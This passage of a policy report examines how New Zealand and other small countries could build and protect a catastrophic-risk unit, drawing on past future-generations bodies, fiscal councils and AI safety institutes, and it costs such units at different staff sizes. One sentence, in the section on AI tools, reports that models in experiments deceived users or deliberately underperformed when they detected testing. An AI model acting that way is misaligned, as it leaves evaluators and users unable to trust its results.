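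They concluded that the new body should be close to both the prime minister and Parliament, with a named leader, funding guaranteed by law and fixed duties to report. This is a sensible list, but a later parliament can repeal any law. Menzies (2018) wrote in *A Partial History of Futures Thinking in New Zealand* that "no government can bind its successors". Judging whether such protections work in practice requires looking at what has happened to bodies that had them.

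### The record of six bodies

The table covers six public bodies whose job was to look beyond the next election. All six worked in places with ten million people or fewer, and all had a basis in law.

| Body | Started | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission for the Future, New Zealand | 1976 | Study the next 30 years, publish, inform MPs | Abolished in 1982 |
| Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, New Zealand | 1986 | Investigate and report to Parliament | Still operating |
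| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | 2001 | Get information, comment on bills, ask for time to study them | Ended in 2006 |
| Ombudsman for future generations, Hungary | 2008 | Investigate complaints, comment on bills, take part in court cases | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations | Still operating |
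| Climate Change Commission, New Zealand | 2019 | Advise on emissions and monitor progress | Still operating, but ministers announced a smaller role in 2025 |

### New Zealand's Commission for the Future

The Commission for the Future is the closest precedent for the unit Boyd and Wilson want, because it was also in New Zealand and studied catastrophes. Robert Muldoon's government appointed its eight members in 1976, chaired by James Duncan, a chemistry professor. A 1977 law required the commission to study the country's long-term possibilities, especially in science and technology, and to report to a minister, inform MPs and encourage public discussion. It published reports, ran two large public surveys and appeared on radio and television, according to Future Times Aotearoa's *How New Zealand Led The World in Futuring* (2021).

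In March 1982 it issued *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster*, in which Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues (1982) concluded that New Zealand could escape the worst of a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. They expected the loss of trading partners to do more harm than fallout. Boyd and Wilson reached much the same conclusion four decades later.

By then the commission was already closing. Preddey and colleagues warned in their preface that its abolition might prevent two companion reports from appearing. A third, on disasters in society, was finished but unpublished when the commission closed. Riddell reported in *Same problems keep arising in N.Z. disasters* that its contributors published it privately and a Labour MP tabled it in Parliament.

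The nuclear work was probably not the only reason the commission was closed, although the McGuinness Institute's *Global Conflict NZ* reports that many people came to blame it. In April 1981, eleven months before the nuclear report, Riddell's *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.’s future* had already called the commission the most obvious planning agency to scrap. People in government found its work vague and full of jargon, and wanted concrete options. Its chief executive, Dick Ryan, had also criticised where the country was heading, then resigned to stand for Parliament for another party, Social Credit. The subject of nuclear war may still have contributed, because a fictional account of a nuclear war by the same group had prompted complaints to every MP in 1980.

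The law gave the commission little protection, because ministers can remove the people who do a body's work even when a statute keeps the body in existence. The Press' *Commission will continue to function* (1982) reported that the commission's two directors were due to leave on 12 May 1982, although only an act of Parliament could abolish the commission itself. It held its last meeting that month. The New Zealand Parliament's *New Zealand Planning Act 1982* (1982), which replaced the 1977 law, did not come into force until 1 October, so the commission existed in law for more than four months after it had stopped meeting.

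The same government created and closed the commission, so protection from the next government would not have helped. A clearer task might have helped, as might a rule that the chief executive stay out of party politics for a year or two after leaving.

The New Zealand Planning Council, a sister body that looked five to ten years ahead and took over some of the commission's functions, shows the opposite danger. Ministers cut it from 14 members to eight and reduced its budget, but let it keep the right to choose its own work and publish its reports, according to *Planning Council to be reduced*, a 1982 article in The Press. The council used that freedom to return to the subject of nuclear war. Its study, led by the ecologist Wren Green with government funding, came out in August 1987 and was covered as far away as New York. Newspapers reported that Cabinet had begun planning for survival.

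It seems to have had little effect. A NZ Herald columnist later found the background papers in the basement of Auckland's library and wrote that the country had ignored their warnings. Between them, the two bodies had warned New Zealand about the same danger twice in five years. The first had lost its staff, and people had stopped listening to the second. The council itself lasted until 1990, according to Menzies.

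### Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations by law in 2001. An ad hoc committee of MPs chose the commissioner, and the Speaker appointed him. He was Shlomo Shoham, a former legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee. The commission could initiate bills, according to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that campaigns for such bodies.

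The strongest power of the Knesset's Commission for Future Generations was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion on a bill. Supporters described this as an informal veto, because a delay can kill a bill when the parliamentary timetable is crowded. Shoham wrote that a commissioner who caused delays "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". As commissioner, he rarely used the power, and only behind the scenes, but MPs still resented it. They let the commission end after one term because of its cost and because they felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). One MP complained that an outside body was making moral judgements that belonged to elected members.

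That complaint would apply less to a unit that estimates the chance of a power cut than to one that claims to speak for people not yet born. Boyd and Wilson want their commissioner to do both jobs. The Israeli case is a reason to keep the two jobs separate, or at least to leave the moral argument about future generations to MPs.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations dealt mainly with the environment. Parliament elected the first one, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. A party with a two-thirds majority took power in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. In 2012 the independent office became a deputy's post under a general ombudsman, though the deputy could still give opinions.

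In a 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson suggested a commissioner for catastrophic risk or a chief risk officer as one defence in case the decay of democratic institutions elsewhere spreads to New Zealand. Hungary's experience is a warning against relying on either office, because a government that is weakening the checks on its power can start with the watchdogs that have the least voter support.

The Welsh commissioner has lasted better. The office has around 20 staff, including some on loan from other public organisations, and each commissioner serves seven years. *A Commission for the Future* (Dale, 2021) contrasts the Welsh law with New Zealand's old commission. New Zealand asked one small body to think about the future, while Wales also required its public bodies to consider how their decisions would affect future generations. The commissioner therefore helps organisations meet a duty they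 already have. That may make the office more useful to them and harder to remove, although Welsh ministers still set its budget. The office's survival is weak evidence for a unit on catastrophic risks, since it has done little on that subject.

### New Zealand's two surviving watchdogs

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment has operated for about forty years under governments of both main parties. The commissioner serves for up to five years and can demand information, but cannot order anyone to act. Menzies considered the office more independent than most advisory bodies because it reports to Parliament rather than to the government of the day. The office may have survived partly because it cannot block decisions, so a minister who dislikes a report can leave it unanswered.

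The Climate Change Commission has a more demanding role. It advises on the country's emissions limits, and ministers who set a different limit must explain why. This makes the commission harder to ignore, which may give ministers more reason to weaken it. In November 2025 the government announced that the commission would stop advising on plans for meeting those limits, though it would still monitor progress. The commission was later threatened with abolition, but the 2026 election result may have removed that threat. It is only seven years old, so it is too early to count it as a lasting success.

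### What six cases can show

Three of the six bodies still operate as separate offices. Even if the six were a random sample of such bodies, the true survival rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 88%. They are not a random sample, because researchers are more likely to write about a body that ended in a quarrel or became a model for others. Australia also had a Commission for the Future, which lasted twelve years, had four directors and spent more than A$8 million. The government then privatised it, and it disappeared.

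The cases show more clearly what doesn't make a unit last than what does. A law is not enough, because all six bodies had one and not all of them lasted. Avoiding strong powers is not enough either, since New Zealand's commission had none and still closed. Survival also doesn't prove that a body was useful. The Planning Council outlived the commission by eight years but did not get the country to prepare for nuclear war.

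### Evidence from fiscal councils

Fiscal councils provide a larger sample, since dozens of countries have one. These public bodies check a government's budget forecasts and report on whether it is following its own rules on debt and spending. Like a risk unit, they have expertise and a right to publish, but usually no power over decisions.

In a 2018 paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues compared budget forecasts with actual outcomes. Countries with a fiscal council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and to comply better with their fiscal rules. The economists called their evidence tentative. A government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to set up a council, so the better results may be partly due to that preference and not only to the council.

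Design seems to matter too. In a 2014 IMF paper, Debrun and Tidiane Kinda linked stronger budgets to fiscal councils that were free of political control, assessed forecasts publicly and had a strong presence in public debate. This fits New Zealand's experience, where the right to publish had little effect once the public had stopped listening.

The effect of staffing is harder to isolate, because councils with more staff usually have bigger jobs. The US Congressional Budget Office has more than 200 staff and estimates the cost of most bills that reach a vote. Ireland's council has a handful and mostly checks official forecasts and compliance with fiscal rules. Comparing their influence would not show what ten more analysts would achieve at the Irish council. It is safer to conclude that a council needs enough people to do its legal duties without borrowing staff from the ministry it checks.

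Hungary shows how quickly a government can dismantle an independent unit. Its fiscal council began work in 2009 with a respected chairman and a staff of economists. After it criticised the new government's plans in late 2010, parliament removed most of its funding and the staff lost their jobs. A council still exists, but without its own analysts. Ireland gives its fiscal council some protection by paying for it from a central fund, up to a legal limit that rises with inflation, so ministers who want to cut the money must change the law in public.

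A catastrophic risk unit would find it harder to earn a reputation this way. Anyone can check a budget forecast against the actual figures each year, but nobody can score an estimate that nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of happening. The unit could make some predictions that others can check, such as whether a public AI model will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack within twelve months. A good record on these would give ministers some reason to trust the unit's other estimates and would make closing the unit more embarrassing.

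### How the British and American AI institutes changed

The British and American AI safety institutes had none of the six bodies' legal protections. British ministers created theirs in November 2023 without legislation, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts two changes of mandate in 15 months, which narrowed the institute's focus from AI safety in general to national security. The institute stopped working on bias and discrimination.

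In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but the department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to protect American companies from regulation abroad that the department considers unnecessary.

The American change matters to a small country mainly because it affects how independent the country's own unit should be from partners. The American institute may test models as carefully as before, but part of its job is now to represent American interests. If it reported that a Chinese model was unsafe, or that a foreign rule on American models was unnecessary, an official in New Zealand or Estonia should want a second opinion. Britain's institute could often provide one, but it also depends on American companies for access to models.

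Rost rated the British institute on six aspects of good governance. Accountability was rated adequate because the institute publishes many of its results and its testing software. Resilience was rated strained because nothing would replace the institute if it lost political support. The worst rating was for its ability to correct the systems it tests, because companies can refuse access. Nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when that happens. These are one researcher's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, and a unit that only advises would not need the power to correct anything. But a small country's unit could easily make refusals public by publishing a yearly list of the companies it had asked for information and the answers it received.

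Both institutes survived a change of government, in 2024 in Britain and in 2025 in the United States, but New Zealand's commission did not, even though it had a basis in law. Ministers may see less need to abolish a body they can easily redirect. The changes to the institutes also had some benefit for people who worry about catastrophes, since a narrower focus on security left more room for work on weapons and cyberattacks. But ministers with the same freedom could turn a catastrophic risk unit into an office for promoting AI. The law should therefore state the unit's purpose in a sentence or two and leave the methods open.

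### Where everyone knows one another

Rules on conflicts of interest depend on having another expert who can take over when one must step aside. Suppose a small country has 25 people who can judge a test of a frontier model. Ten work for companies that build or sell AI products, six hold government grants for AI research, and four work in ministries whose plans the unit would review. A rule that excluded these 20 would leave five candidates, some of whom would not want the job.

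Disclosing conflicts of interest would work better than excluding everyone who has them. Each person would publish their interests and step aside only from the work those interests affect. A researcher with a grant from the business ministry could still study nuclear winter, but someone else would have to judge the ministry's AI programme. The ban on company money and shares should stay absolute for permanent staff, because it is easier for an analyst to sell shares than for a small country to find a replacement.

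Campaigning for a unit creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Some of the people best qualified to run a unit in New Zealand have spent years calling for one. They may run it very well, but they would find it awkward to report that it had achieved little, so someone who had no part in creating the unit should review its results.

This is also a reason to be careful about combining roles, since an officer who helps to run the system cannot give a second opinion on it. In April 2026 Boyd and Wilson suggested that either a parliamentary commissioner or a chief risk officer could provide a "third line of defence". But CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a submission Ord signed with two other researchers, treats the separation between the chief risk officer and the independent third line as fundamental.

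If a small country has nobody left to give that second opinion, it can borrow someone from abroad. The same submission proposed yearly meetings at which chief risk officers from different countries would learn from one another's assessments. Two small countries could go further and review each other's units. A reviewer from Estonia, for example, is unlikely to have relatives or a future employer in Wellington.

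### What the unit can publish

Publication is the unit's main source of influence if ministers stop listening, so secrecy also affects its independence. Boyd and Wilson accept three reasons for removing material from a public risk register, namely that it might reveal weaknesses to an attacker, encourage harmful investments, or damage relations with another country. Otherwise, they think openness should be the default.

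For the attack on the electricity grid, the unit could publish the range of its estimates, the kinds of service at risk, its advice and the government's response. It would withhold the name of the vulnerable software, the location of the critical switches and any test results an ally had supplied in confidence. Citizens do not need those details to ask why the grid has no backup. Once the operator had repaired the weakness, the unit could publish more.

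Some findings are secret only because they are embarrassing. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019, officials released part of the register's entry on terrorism in reply to a media request. The entry rated the threat as very high after the attacks, but Boyd and Wilson could not tell what the rating had been beforehand. The earlier rating would have shown whether the assessment had failed, and by then it would probably have been of no use to an attacker.

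The director should therefore decide what to publish. A minister who wants to withhold something should have to give written reasons to the parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, and the restriction should expire after a year unless the minister renews it. Some allies may then share less with the unit, because MPs can see its papers. Agreeing the terms before any material arrives would avoid most disputes.

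A duty to publish does not ensure that the contents are useful. By late 2022 New Zealand's departments had 19 of the long-term briefings that the law requires, according to *Long-term Insights Briefings* (Menzies, 2022), but the later briefing on hazards left out AI. A unit should have a more specific duty to cover every risk named in its law, including those for which it has no good estimate, and to list possible protective measures alongside them. Boyd and Wilson want a public list of such measures so that people can debate which to pay for.

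Openness will also bring criticism that has little to do with accuracy. In the early 1980s some peace campaigners argued that planning to survive a nuclear war made one more likely. Preddey and colleagues replied that a country as remote as New Zealand should both work for peace and prepare for war. A unit that publishes estimates of AI disasters should expect similar complaints, including from companies that want people to trust their products.

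### The smallest set of protections

The evidence best supports protecting the unit by giving it control over its own staff and money. New Zealand's commission lost its directors before Parliament abolished it, and Hungary's fiscal council lost its analysts although a council remained. The law should fund the unit for about five years at a time and require a vote in parliament before ministers can cut the money or dismiss the director early. A determined majority could still do either, but the vote would make the decision slow and public.

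The unit also needs the right to publish without permission, and a rule that ministers must answer within a fixed time, perhaps three months. The answer can be a refusal, as long as it gives a reason. The Planning Council could publish without permission, but ministers had no duty to answer within a fixed time, and its study ended up in a basement.

The law should name the risks, including AI, and limit the unit to analysis and advice. This would guard against the vagueness that hurt New Zealand's commission and the interference that Israeli MPs resented. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes from one case of each problem. Rules on shares, company money and declared interests rest mostly on common sense, but they cost almost nothing.

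None of this can guarantee that the unit survives, so it should also leave its work where others can use it. Duncan and his colleagues set up a charitable trust in 1982 with $1 in the bank, and kept the commission's work going in some form until 2013. Britain's institute has released its testing software, which people could still use if the institute closed. A unit could deposit its public reports, data and methods with a national library and a university each year, and its secret papers with the parliamentary committee.

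A microstate with one part-time official cannot reproduce all of this, but it could still let the official publish a short report every year, require a minister to respond to it, and pay someone from a neighbouring country to check it.

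## The staff and money a unit needs

A guaranteed budget protects a unit only if it pays for enough people to do the work. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson suggested spending perhaps 0.01% of GDP, which they estimated at about NZ$25 million for the first year. They listed the kinds of specialists the unit should hire, from AI engineers to historians and ethicists, but did not say how many. They expected later needs to become clearer after the first round of work.

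The NZ$25 million figure was more a starting point than a costing. It is 0.01% of NZ$250 billion, but New Zealand's GDP was already a little over NZ$300 billion, so 0.01% of GDP was more than NZ$30 million. Growth and inflation have since raised that to about NZ$43 million, although nobody has shown that the work now costs more.

### Why the British design was so much cheaper

In 2021 Ord priced a minimal version of the three-lines design for Britain at £8.26 million a year. Of this, £4.12 million would pay for the 48 posts and £4.14 million for a first set of improvements. More than half of the improvement money would go to AI, to pay for 16 AI specialists to work across government, a small team to recruit them, and six experts to track progress in the technology.

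£8.26 million was about NZ$16 million at the time, so Boyd and Wilson wanted more than one and a half times as much for a country with less than a tenth of Britain's population. Under the 0.01% rule, Britain would have spent about £230 million.

The two proposals differ mainly in method. Ord listed posts and added up their costs, while Boyd and Wilson chose a share of national income that seemed reasonable as insurance. Ord also left out some expensive items, such as a pool of computing power for safety researchers, because nobody had costed them yet. Britain already had large departments and universities full of specialists, so many of Ord's new officials would only have to coordinate other people's work.

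Ord's budget also gives a realistic cost for an official. A typical post had a salary of £49,700, but pension, tax and office costs brought the total to £78,960, about 1.6 times the salary. The average cost across all 48 posts was £86,000, or about US$115,000 at recent exchange rates. Pay has risen since 2021 and AI engineers cost more than coordinators, so the calculations below assume US$200,000 a year for each specialist, including office, equipment and training.

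### What AI safety institutes spend

The institutes that test AI models provide another comparison. The British figure is from the science and technology department (DSIT, 2025), the Canadian one from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and the Australian one from AAP. Amounts per resident are rounded.

| Body | Budget | Average per year | Per resident per year |
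|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | £240 million over four years from 2026–27 | £60 million | US$1.20 |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | C$10 million | US$0.20 |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million over four years from 2025–26 | A$7.5 million | US$0.20 |
| Unit proposed for New Zealand in 2020 | NZ$25 million in the first year | NZ$25 million | US$3 |

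These budgets are changing quickly. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Canada's institute is one of four bodies sharing more than C$200 million in new commitments (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). After an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*), which could add to its spending. The table omits Singapore because the S$50 million for its university centre covered much more than the institute.

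None of the three institutes in the table gets close to 0.01% of GDP. Even if Britain's received the whole £120 million in one year, its budget would be about 0.006%. The Australian MP Kate Chaney wanted A$100 million a year for Australia's institute. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) called this minor beside a federal budget of A$735 billion. It would be about 0.004% of Australia's GDP. According to the blog Failure First, 77% of the 139 AI safety professionals surveyed by the charity Good Ancestors recommended at least A$25 million a year, more than three times what Australia's institute gets. However, people who work in AI safety have an obvious interest in more funding for it.

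Testing advanced AI models is expensive. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 such models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. Its budget works out at up to £600,000 per member of technical staff, seven times the cost of Ord's average post. The figure is higher because the budget also has to cover other staff, computing power and grants.

Spending per resident is a poor guide to what a small country needs, because testing a new model costs the same whether it protects five million people or 70 million. If New Zealand spent as much per resident as Australia, it would have about US$1 million a year, enough for five specialists. At Britain's rate, it could afford about 30.

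### Applying the 0.01% rule to smaller economies

A fixed share of GDP has the same weakness. The table applies the 0.01% rule to rounded 2024 GDP figures and assumes a specialist costs US$200,000 in every country.

| Country | Population | GDP | 0.01% of GDP | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | US$550 billion | US$55 million | 275 |
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | US$260 billion | US$26 million | 130 |
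| Estonia | 1.4 million | US$43 billion | US$4.3 million | 21 |
| Iceland | 390,000 | US$33 billion | US$3.3 million | 16 |
| Malta | 570,000 | US$24 billion | US$2.4 million | 12 |
| Seychelles | 120,000 | US$2.2 billion | US$220,000 | 1 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | US$60 million | US$6,000 | Less than two weeks of one person's time |

Under the rule, a country needs a GDP of about US$20 billion to pay for ten people. With US$2–4 billion it can pay for one or two, and with less it cannot pay one specialist for a full year. Lower local salaries help, but not enough for the smallest countries. Even if a specialist cost only US$50,000 a year, Tuvalu could pay one for only about six weeks. Tuvalu and eight other small Pacific states, including Samoa and Vanuatu, have a combined GDP of a little over US$4 billion, so they could pool their money and share two people.

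The rule is too generous for New Zealand and Singapore. New Zealand does not need 130 specialists to read, estimate and advise. Iceland would have trouble finding people. Sixteen specialists there would be as large a share of the population as more than 200 in New Zealand, and many of them would have to leave hospitals, power companies or the university, where the country also needs them.

The rule fails because much of the work does not grow with the economy. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war takes as long to produce in Malta as in Singapore, and Malta could use Singapore's. Larger countries have more ports, hospitals and power companies to check, but a country that is ten times richer doesn't need ten times as many analysts. A government would do better to decide what work it wants done, count the people required and then calculate the cost.

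### Three sizes of unit

The costs below include US$200,000 for each person, plus another 25% for travel, exercises and outside contracts. The largest unit also needs about US$4 million a year for computing power, secure systems and outside help with testing.

| Size | Cost per year | What it can do | What it must leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | US$0.5 million (NZ$0.8 million) | Read foreign findings and explain what they mean for the country | A national assessment, regular exercises and all but the simplest tests |
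| About ten | US$2.5 million (NZ$4 million) | Assess the main risks together, run exercises and commission tests | Large tests of new models |
| About forty | US$14 million (NZ$23 million) | All of the above, and test models itself | Testing every new model for every danger |

Two people work about 440 days a year between them. New Zealand lists 28 national risks, so a two-person unit could spend less than 16 days a year on each, even if it did nothing else. It should not attempt a full assessment, but it could respond to specific developments. For example, it could read the results of a foreign test of an AI model's hacking ability, ask the grid operator whether it uses the software the model was tested against, and send the minister a two-page note by the end of the week. It could also take part in exercises that other departments organise.

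A team of ten has about 2,200 working days a year. If half went to a yearly assessment, each risk would get 39 days, enough to update an estimate and check the main protective measures but not for much original research. The unit could have a director and two experts on disease and biotechnology alongside the three people working only on AI. The other four could cover nuclear war and trade, statistics, exercises, and following up on the government's responses to the unit's advice.

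This leaves no permanent post for the historian or the ethicist. Both would be useful, but not every week, so short contracts would be enough. A historian could spend three months studying how the country coped when imports stopped during the Second World War, and an ethicist could advise on how to compare deaths at home with deaths abroad.

A unit of 40 people could have about 20 engineers. It could write tests in local languages, run them on each important model and lead part of an international exercise. It would still have less than half the technical staff of Britain's institute, so it should specialise, perhaps in fraud or in attacks on the kinds of infrastructure the country uses.

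Forty staff is not a strict minimum for testing. Australia intends to test frontier models on an average budget of about US$5 million a year. Its AI Safety Institute also works with leading AI developers under memorandums of understanding, although such agreements may not include access to models before release.

A unit can do some testing without any agreement, by downloading open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A small unit could therefore test on its own computers roughly what the best closed models could do half a year before. It could also use the gap to estimate how long it has to prepare. If a new closed model is unusually good at breaking into control systems,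 anyone may be able to download one nearly as capable within months.

The 2020 proposal would therefore have paid for a testing institute, while the tasks that Boyd and Wilson described need about ten people. If ministers always took its advice and the measures were free, a unit of that size, at NZ$4 million a year, would cover its cost by cutting the yearly chance of a NZ$100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 25,000. At NZ$25 million a year, the cut would have to be 1 in 4,000.

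### Finding people and keeping them

Money alone will not fill the posts. The head of Ord's AI unit would have earned £58,800, and leading AI companies can pay experienced engineers several times that. A small country cannot match those salaries, but it can narrow the gap for a few key people. Paying two engineers US$100,000 a year above the normal rate would add 8% to the cost of a ten-person unit, and might mean that they earned more than their director. Public services dislike such exceptions because other departments soon ask for the same.

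Some experts will accept lower pay for work they think matters. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), many of those Good Ancestors surveyed were excited by the opportunities at Australia's new institute but warned that too much red tape could keep the best people away.

Slow hiring is part of this problem. In November 2025 officials told Australia's industry minister that recruiting staff and buying computer systems for the institute would take several months, partly because of the summer holidays. They expected in-house testing of frontier models to begin by the end of April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). An engineer with an offer from a company may not wait that long. The plan also relied on the department's existing staff to handle personnel, technology, property and communications.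 A unit of two or ten people could not do all this itself, which is a practical reason to put it inside a larger organisation.

Security clearance can add months to hiring. It often requires citizenship or many years of residence, which excludes some of the foreign experts small countries depend on. Most analysis of catastrophic risks uses public sources, so a unit can hire people without clearance and limit secret work to a few posts. At least two people should have clearance so that they can check each other's work on secret material.

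Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, can build skills faster than recruitment. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson suggested sending staff from government, universities and non-profit organisations to the Future of Humanity Institute (which closed in 2024), the Cambridge centre and OpenAI. A secondment to OpenAI would now be awkward, because the unit might have to assess OpenAI's models soon afterwards. A year at the British or Singaporean institute would teach similar skills with less conflict of interest. The host may offer the visitor a permanent job, so the unit should require people to return for at least as long as they were away.

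Small teams are also easily damaged when someone leaves. If each specialist has a chance *p* of leaving in a given year, the chance that a team of *n* loses at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a two-person unit has a 36% chance each year of losing at least half its staff. A team of ten will lose someone in almost nine years out of ten, but usually only a tenth or a fifth of its staff. The three-person AI group within that team is more fragile because it has a 49% chance each year of losing at least a third of its members. The unit can limit the damage by having two people work on every important question and by writing down its methods. It could also keep a university engineer on a part-time contract, ready to take over for a few months.

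Public service cuts will make all this harder in New Zealand. In 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced plans to cut another 8,700 public service jobs, The Spinoff reported. A unit of ten would add only one post for every 870 cut, but a minister would still have to explain why the government was hiring people to study future risks while it dismissed other staff. Departments under pressure would be less willing to lend people, and might have nobody left to answer the unit's questions about their computer systems. The cuts could also make some experienced officials available to hire. Someone who has run a hospital's emergency planning for 20 years may be more useful to the unit than another graduate in AI policy.

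### What AI tools change

Willis was optimistic that AI would help to make up for the lost staff. This is partly true for a risk unit. An AI model can now read hundreds of papers overnight, translate them, summarise the disagreements and draft a scenario for an exercise. It can also write much of the code for a test. Boyd and Wilson wanted permanent staff partly to keep up with the literature on AI safety, and that reason for a standing unit is now weaker.

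The smallest countries may gain the most from AI models. An official who spends one day a week on catastrophic risks could previously read a few reports a month. With a good model, the same official could check every morning whether anything new affected the country's port, hospital or undersea cable.

The cost of using a model of a given ability is also falling fast, so a test that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year. But the testing budget may not fall, because the unit will always need to test the newest models to learn about the latest dangers. Those models usually cost the most to use, and tests of AI agents are becoming longer.

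AI tools cannot get a unit confidential information, such as which control software a power company runs or an ally's secret warnings. Even when the unit has such information, giving it to a model on a foreign company's servers may be unsafe. The unit could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would be somewhat less capable.

It also matters that government staff make the request for access. Being part of government helped the first AI safety institutes get access to leading models and gave them more leverage over unwilling companies, according to a study summarised in *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024).

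AI models can replace staff's reading more easily than their judgement. If every small country asks the same model how likely an engineered pandemic is, they may all get the same mistaken answer and take the agreement as confirmation. Checking a model's answers is especially important when the subject is AI itself. The Australian research centre ADM+S points out that in some experiments models have deceived users, or detected that they were being tested and deliberately done worse. A unit should therefore check one model's assessment of another before relying on it.

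Such checks can be quick. Suppose a model grades 500 test answers and a person checks 50 of them at random. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the person has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of finding no mistakes. If it is wrong 35% of the time, as when models graded the network's Telugu tests, the person is almost certain to find some. But the person has to know Telugu, and cheaper AI will not help a country that has nobody able to do the checking.

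Finally, someone has to be accountable for the advice. If a minister shuts down a hospital system because of a warning that proves false, a parliamentary committee can ask the director why the unit gave it, and the director cannot reasonably answer just by citing an AI model's output. This is a reason to keep at least one experienced person in even the smallest arrangement, however good the tools become. Larger units should also keep hiring some junior analysts, although AI can do much of their reading, because otherwise nobody will learn enough to replace the senior ones.

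AI companies may offer their tools for free. HM Treasury has announced that Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A small country would find such an offer hard to refuse, but a unit that assesses these companies' models should treat free credits as company funding, and a ten-person unit can afford to buy the access it needs.

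### What else the money could buy

A ten-person unit for New Zealand would cost NZ$4 million a year. That money could instead pay for more than 30 nurses, at roughly NZ$120,000 each including costs beyond salary. It could also add about one day to the country's diesel stock, since an extra week costs NZ$27.5 million a year. The full NZ$25 million would add a little over six days.

The diesel would protect the country in a fuel crisis even if no one gave any further advice, but it would not help in a pandemic or a failure of hospital software. A unit could work on all three. A unit of forty compares much less favourably with the diesel. It would cost almost as much as another week's supply, and to justify that it would have to find something that foreign institutes had missed, or that a smaller team could not have learned from them.

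Research grants are another option. Canada's institute pays outside experts through the research organisation CIFAR and also runs projects that the government chooses (Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), somewhat less than a ten-person unit would cost. Grants can support specialists who would never join the public service, and the results help other countries too. But researchers follow their own interests, and a grant does not give them the right to question the electricity company or the duty to brief a minister.

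New Zealand's government has committed up to NZ$70 million over seven years to an AI research platform intended to speed up innovation and help technology businesses grow, according to MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025). One of the five shortlisted concepts, led by the University of Auckland, included large simulations to test whether AI agents were reliable and aligned with New Zealand values. If the government reserved a tenth of the platform's money for safety testing, that would provide about NZ$1 million a year, enough for three engineers at a university. They could do the technical work for a two-person unit in the public service, and the government would need less than NZ$1 million in new money.
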